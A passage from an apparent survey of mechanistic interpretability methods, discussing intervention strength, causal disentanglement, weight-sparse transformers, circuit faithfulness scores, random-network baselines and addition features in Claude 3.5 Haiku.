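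Setting a feature to a value outside its normal range can activate parts of the network that the feature does not normally affect. Suppose a feature's activation x normally ranges from 0 to 2, and a later neuron computes ReLU(−x − 3). The neuron is off throughout that range. If x is 2, multiplying it by −1 gives −2, and the neuron stays off. Multiplying it by −5 gives −10, and the neuron's activation jumps to 7. An effect that appears only with the −5 multiplier may therefore come from this neuron and not from the mechanism in the graph.

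Ameisen and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation, that they need large factors because each experiment captures only part of the mechanism. A supernode may omit some relevant features, for example, so the researcher has to push the others harder to compensate. Measuring the effect at several strengths helps distinguish the two explanations. An effect that grows steadily from small changes is more likely to reflect ordinary processing than one that appears suddenly beyond the normal range.

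Using different intervention ranges can also distort comparisons between methods. In one analysis by Kadu and colleagues, single-site patches extended to 1.5 times the recorded difference between prompts, in both directions, while joint patches used only recorded values. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patching seemed to miss something that single-site patching detected. When both methods used the same range, the number fell to 9.

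Controls can show that a strong intervention is at least specific. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku ends a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" are active at the line break, before the model writes the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the final word's probability only when done at the line break. Mazur and colleagues removed reflections from images by suppressing important features. When they suppressed two features that a graph ranked as unimportant, at the same strength, none of the 85 images changed. These controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a dormant path that only one direction activates.

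### Interventions that would identify the features

All these experiments take the features as given and test what they do. Research on causal representation learning asks whether interventions can also reveal what the hidden variables are. Under suitable conditions, they can. Squires, Seigal and colleagues proved one such result in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2023). Applied to a network's activations, its main conditions are:

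- The latents affect one another through linear equations with independent noise, and no latent is its own indirect cause.
- The activations are a fixed linear function of the latents, and different latent values always give different activations.
- For every latent, there is a dataset in which an intervention changed the equation for that latent and no other.
- Each intervention cuts its latent off from the latent's usual causes.

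The data then determine the latents up to their order and scale. If the interventions only change the influence of a latent's causes, the data still determine which latents are upstream of which, but not every direct connection. If even one latent has no intervention, different models can fit the data equally well.

A small example shows why interventions help. Suppose the activations are pd₁ + qd₂, where the latents p and q are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. If d₁ is (0.71, 0.71) and d₂ is (−0.71, 0.71), the activations form a round cloud, whose shape doesn't reveal the two directions, as in ICA. If an intervention then raises the variance of p to 4 and leaves q alone, the cloud stretches along d₁, which reveals that direction. A second intervention, on q, reveals d₂. The researcher does not need to know which latent changed, but does need to know that only one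 did.

Editing a learned feature cannot replace these interventions, because the researcher has to choose a direction first. If the dictionary wrongly contains the direction (1, 0), adding variation to that feature stretches the cloud along (1, 0), just as it would if (1, 0) were a real latent. Any other direction would seem to be confirmed in the same way. The response of later layers is informative, but only about what those layers do with the chosen direction. Removing a learned feature can also confirm a biased edge, as it did when the feature u was missing and the feature for s had absorbed its effect.

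Changing the prompt avoids this circularity, because the researcher makes the change without using the dictionary. But editing a prompt rarely changes only one latent. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the city, the state, the region and the spelling, and may also change which features a TopK dictionary selects. For every latent in the model, the researcher would need many pairs of prompts that vary one property while the others stay fixed or vary independently.

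Superposition also violates the condition that different latent values give different activations if the function is linear, because there are more latents than dimensions. Sparsity might make up for this, but that would need a separate proof. Carefully chosen prompts can still test a particular feature. If a supposed Texas feature responds to many Texan cities in varied sentences, and not to similar cities elsewhere, that is evidence for its label obtained without editing the feature.

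## Tests against known mechanisms and random networks

Most of the experiments so far test explanations of networks whose mechanism nobody knows for certain. Researchers can run a stricter test by building a network with a known mechanism and checking whether the explanation matches it. They can also try a method on a network with random weights. Such a network has no learned mechanism, so a convincing explanation of it casts doubt on the method.

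### Networks with a built-in circuit

Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows where the network stores every variable. Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the components of compiled networks rarely interact. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of small transformers that are trained to contain a specified circuit and are closer to ordinary networks.

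Researchers have mostly used these networks to test circuits whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. When an MLP layer is a single node, the test cannot show whether a transcoder has split the layer's computation into the right features.

Researchers have tested feature graphs against known mechanisms mainly in smaller examples, such as Olah's absolute-value layer and the two-layer logic network of Lange and colleagues, where transcoders matched the outputs by the wrong steps. A few have also used features to study behaviours that other people had already explained. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with attribution graphs. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small completes phrases like "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The earlier explanation of that behaviour came from analysing a trained network, so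 if the two explanations disagree, either could be wrong.

### Models with few weights

Another option is to train a model whose weights people can understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

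They wrote 20 tasks, each with two completions to choose between, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that performs well when every other node is frozen at its average value. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one non-zero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training text. They did not use a learned dictionary.

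The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The model still performs the task almost perfectly with everything outside the circuit frozen. In general, ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damages performance on its task.

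A second circuit led to a prediction about new inputs. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and applies a threshold. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket, two brackets among 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, while two among 40 give 0.05. That is less than the 0.125 from one bracket among 8, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues ran the whole model, not just the circuit, and found that it does. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake and may use the same method, though the shared error doesn't prove it.

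These models come closer than InterpBench to a natural mechanism that people can read, but nobody specified the mechanism in advance. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and removed some unneeded nodes by hand. The components in the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further by explaining single weights without starting from a task. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained this way, far more than in dense models.

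Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built on learned features may partly reflect the chosen abstractions. A researcher could check this by training a transcoder on a weight-sparse model and comparing the resulting attribution graph with the circuit in the weights. But a good result might not carry over to dense models, where superposition is probably much greater. Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

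One preliminary method for explaining an existing dense model is to train a weight-sparse model alongside it, with maps that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. The pair is trained to reproduce the dense model's output even when a run switches from one model to the other partway through. This limits how far the two models' intermediate steps can diverge, but the sparse model is still a replacement for the dense model, so its mechanistic faithfulness needs testing in the same way as a transcoder's.

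### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores by which they choose between explanations. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how often a circuit faithfulness score ranks the worse of two circuits above the better one when both have the same number of connections. They used ten InterpBench networks, with reference circuits supplied by the benchmark, and four tasks in pretrained language models, with reference circuits from published human analyses. The four tasks were naming the person who receives an object, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms.

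Their main score compares the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's while replacing all signals from outside the circuit. They then measured, on separate prompts, how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model (or, for the year task, a valid year). A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better score does worse on this second measure. The table covers circuits found by four automated methods, with replacement signals taken from other prompts. The loss is the average difference in performance, in percentage points, between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

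| Method | Language models: misranked | Loss | InterpBench: misranked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG, a refinement that uses integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC, which removes connections that have little effect | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

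Most of these mistakes involve circuits that perform almost equally well. Some also reflect a difference between the two measures. Suppose the full model gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. One circuit gives 0.48 and 0.52, and another gives 0.95 and 0.05. The first is much closer to the model, with a divergence of 0.01 compared with 0.69, but only the second gives the higher probability to the same answer as the model. It isn't obvious that the second is the better explanation.

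The mistakes are more serious when researchers replace outside signals with zeros. Geng and colleagues made variants of the reference circuits by swapping some of their components. On the year task, using zeros raised the share of misranked variants from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent, and the higher-ranked circuit was worse by 25.5 points on average. In one InterpBench network, the score ranked a variant above the built-in circuit in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points.

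This probably happens because a circuit's components still receive the replaced signals and respond to them. To test this, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one such change corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find the change and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. Because they tried up to 50 changes per pair, the test shows that the surrounding signals can determine a ranking, but not how often they are the main cause of a mistake.

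Even the second measure cannot identify the true mechanism. In all ten InterpBench networks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the full model, on average, at least as often as the built-in circuit did. They might contain the built-in mechanism and make better use of the same number of connections, but agreement alone cannot establish that. The human references are even less certain. The published circuit for Python documentation gave the model's answer on only 34 per cent of test prompts.

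These rates do not apply to replacement and completeness scores, which are computed from an attribution graph's edges rather than by ablating everything outside a subgraph. But the rates are a reason for caution when someone runs a few supernodes in isolation and takes a good match with the model's output as proof of the mechanism.

### Different settings, different circuits

Two competent researchers may also choose different settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much this changes the result for GPT-2 small on one task, naming the person who receives an object. The European Union's AI Act prompted the study by requiring providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. An explanation would be weak evidence of that logic if a second analyst using the same tool would have produced a contradictory one.

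Mahale varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the replacement for ablated signals and the measure of success, taking every setting from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether it is concentrated in a few components or spread over many. The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement, at 41 per cent, was that the behaviour depends mainly on many components in early layers, followed by a few components in late layers, at 28 per cent.

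Much of this variation comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of equal size disagreed in 38.2 per cent of pairs, so the discovered circuits carry information about the model. No single choice explained the variation. Fixing the measure of success had the largest effect, but it lowered the original disagreement only to 59.4 per cent. Changing the random sample of prompts had almost no effect.

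The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its connections. If the circuits were different descriptions of one mechanism, they should still succeed and fail on the same prompts. They agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but circuits with the same success rates would agree almost as often by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.015).

That result is weaker evidence of rival mechanisms than it appears. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, roughly the rate of guessing between two names, so they do not explain the behaviour. Agreement was also close to chance among larger circuits, which were right up to 95 per cent of the time. But for those circuits the measure depends on a few failures, and two circuits with the same mechanism could fail on different prompts if ablation disturbs them differently.

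### One mechanism or several

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that very different circuits can be interchangeable. The study used a copying task in which a model sees five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five again, and must then produce the target. The researchers kept the task and the discovery settings fixed, and varied only how common the words were in the training text. They ran five Pythia models on three samples from each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

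Repeated runs on words from the same frequency band produced different circuits. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits from a band. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which had at first seemed to show that the model processed common and rare words differently.

These differences had little effect on how well the circuits performed. A circuit from one sample reached between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of the original accuracy on another sample from the same band. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found in only one condition to those common to all five, performance improved almost as much on the other conditions as on that one. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy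 gap between the common core and the full circuits.

They also replaced the activations for a word from one band with those for a word from another band. In the four larger models, the output changed to match the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time. As a control, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. The negative result for word frequency is therefore unlikely to be due to a failure of the tests.

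The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits that mostly worked, found with one set of settings, whereas Mahale included many that barely worked. Different settings can also search for different kinds of circuit. A search for enough components to produce the answer may leave out a backup head, while a search for every component whose removal hurts performance may include it, so the resulting circuits can differ without either being wrong.

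Despite the variation, the shared core supports the claim that the model copies by finding an earlier match and repeating what followed it, because the core is rich in heads known to do this. There is much weaker support for the claim that a particular connection is part of the mechanism, since a second run may not include that connection.

Two circuits can perform equally well while taking different steps, as the exhaustive searches of small networks showed. The swaps between frequency bands are better evidence because they test the model's internal states. But they show only that the model handles common and rare words interchangeably, not that any two of the 75 circuits compute the answer in the same way.

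Scoring rules can hide the variation. When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection from its components, including connections that the search rejected. For the connections common to all conditions in the largest Pythia model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. A score calculated this way is weak evidence about whether the search chose the right connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits of learned features vary in the same way. The dictionary and the prompt fix every edge of an attribution graph before pruning, which removes one source of variation, but others remain, including the dictionary's seed and size, the pruning threshold and the grouping into supernodes. A study like Mahale's could vary these choices and measure how often the conclusion changes, preferably using only graphs whose predictions have passed the same intervention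 tests.

### Random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar false positives from studies of networks with random weights:

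- Maps of the parts of an image that most influence a classifier can still look plausible after researchers randomise its weights.
- SAEs find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.
- Searches for circuits can succeed on random networks, as the alignment searches of Sutter and colleagues did.

The result for SAEs matters most for attribution graphs. An untrained transformer still passes on information about the words it receives, so a feature that is active on one word can reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. Clear labels on the nodes are therefore not enough to show that a graph describes a learned mechanism.

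Méloux and colleagues propose running every method on random versions of the network as well and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

One test used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT did better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 20 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies.

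With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one random network does as well as the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. The trained network therefore has to do better than all 20 to meet the usual threshold of 0.05, and failing to do so is only weak evidence that it learned nothing relevant. More random networks would make the test more sensitive.

For an attribution graph, one could train a transcoder on each random network, build graphs for the same prompts, and compare how well these graphs and the original predict the effects of interventions. If the original predicts them better, that would show that its success depends on what the network learned, but the graph could still be wrong. A transcoder that reads v where a trained MLP reads u could easily pass, since its graph would still predict many interventions better than a graph of a random network.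 Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a very low bar.

They want researchers to go further and treat explanations as statistical estimates. A study would specify the causal questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation it will consider, and how it measures error. For an attribution graph, the questions might be the effects of removing each feature on a set of prompts, the candidates all graphs with up to 50 nodes over any dictionary of a given size, and the error the difference between predicted and measured effects. The explanation is then identifiable if one candidate has a lower expected error than all the others, except those that differ from it only in harmless ways.

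The study would then report a set of plausible explanations instead of a single graph. The researcher can be more confident in an arrow that appears in 95 of 100 graphs built from new samples of prompts and new dictionaries than in one that appears in 40. But if every dictionary has the same bias, the graphs will all contain the same wrong arrow, just as a larger sample of pupils would not reveal the effect of family income. More questions, particularly about interventions for which the explanations predict different results, can rule out explanations that more data of the same kind cannot.

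### Ten thousand sums

Addition is the most favourable case for checking learned features in a large language model. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and it answered every one correctly. For each relevant feature at the equals sign, they drew a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other, and coloured each square by the feature's activation. The grid completely describes when the feature is active on these prompts.

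The shapes in the grids reveal what the features respond to. A stripe parallel to one side means that a feature depends on only one of the numbers. A diagonal band means that it depends on their sum, and a regular pattern of dots means that it depends on the final digits. The main groups were:

| Group | Example of what activates a feature |
|---|---|
| Features for one number | A number ending in 9, or a number close to 59 |
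| Lookup-table features | One number ending in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum features | A sum ending in 5, or a sum of about 92 |

The graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the final digit and the size of the answer. In it, the features for single numbers feed the lookup-table features, which feed the sum features. Suppressing the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers, which is consistent with losing the final digit but keeping the approximate size.

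Ameisen and colleagues also used all 10,000 sums to study connections beyond one prompt. They kept only features active on at least ten sums, to filter out virtual weights that have no effect in practice. Most of the remaining connections made sense from the grids alone. For example, features for a sum ending in 5 receive input from lookup-table features for the pairs 6 and 9, and 7 and 8.

Before drawing the grids, Ameisen and colleagues labelled features in the usual way, by reading passages that activated them, and some of these labels were wrong. For example, they took a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They could not have found the mistake from the passages, because adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 always gives a sum ending in 5. The two labels differ only on sums where the feature is inactive. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, but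 only 200 of those combine a final 6 with a final 9 in either order. The wrong label would therefore predict activity on 800 sums where a feature for 6 and 9 is off.

They also confused features that estimate size with different precision. In other cases, they could not tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the text. The grid avoids this problem because it includes every combination of numbers equally often, so no two properties of the separate numbers are correlated by accident.

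Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons in other models and found a collection of rules of thumb for the size and final digits of sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how models represent numbers and found periodic patterns, which are consistent with models calculating different remainders separately and combining them at the end. This agreement makes it more likely that the separate paths for size and final digit are part of the model rather than products of the dictionary.

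The individual lookup-table features are less certain. A single threshold cannot pick out exactly the pairs with a given sum, so the model needs some intermediate step, but it may divide that step into different cases than the dictionary does. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to split up the calculation, and suspect that some of the less important periodic ones are artefacts. Interventions are needed to test whether the model uses a feature, because the grids show only when it is active.

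Ordinary language has no such grid. To find a feature that makes the model output "during", Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that the model completes with that word. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because it represents a narrower context. Nobody can check this by listing every context in which "during" might come next. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be much less reliable still for dozens of similar features related to refusing requests, where it is also unclear which inputs a correct label should cover.
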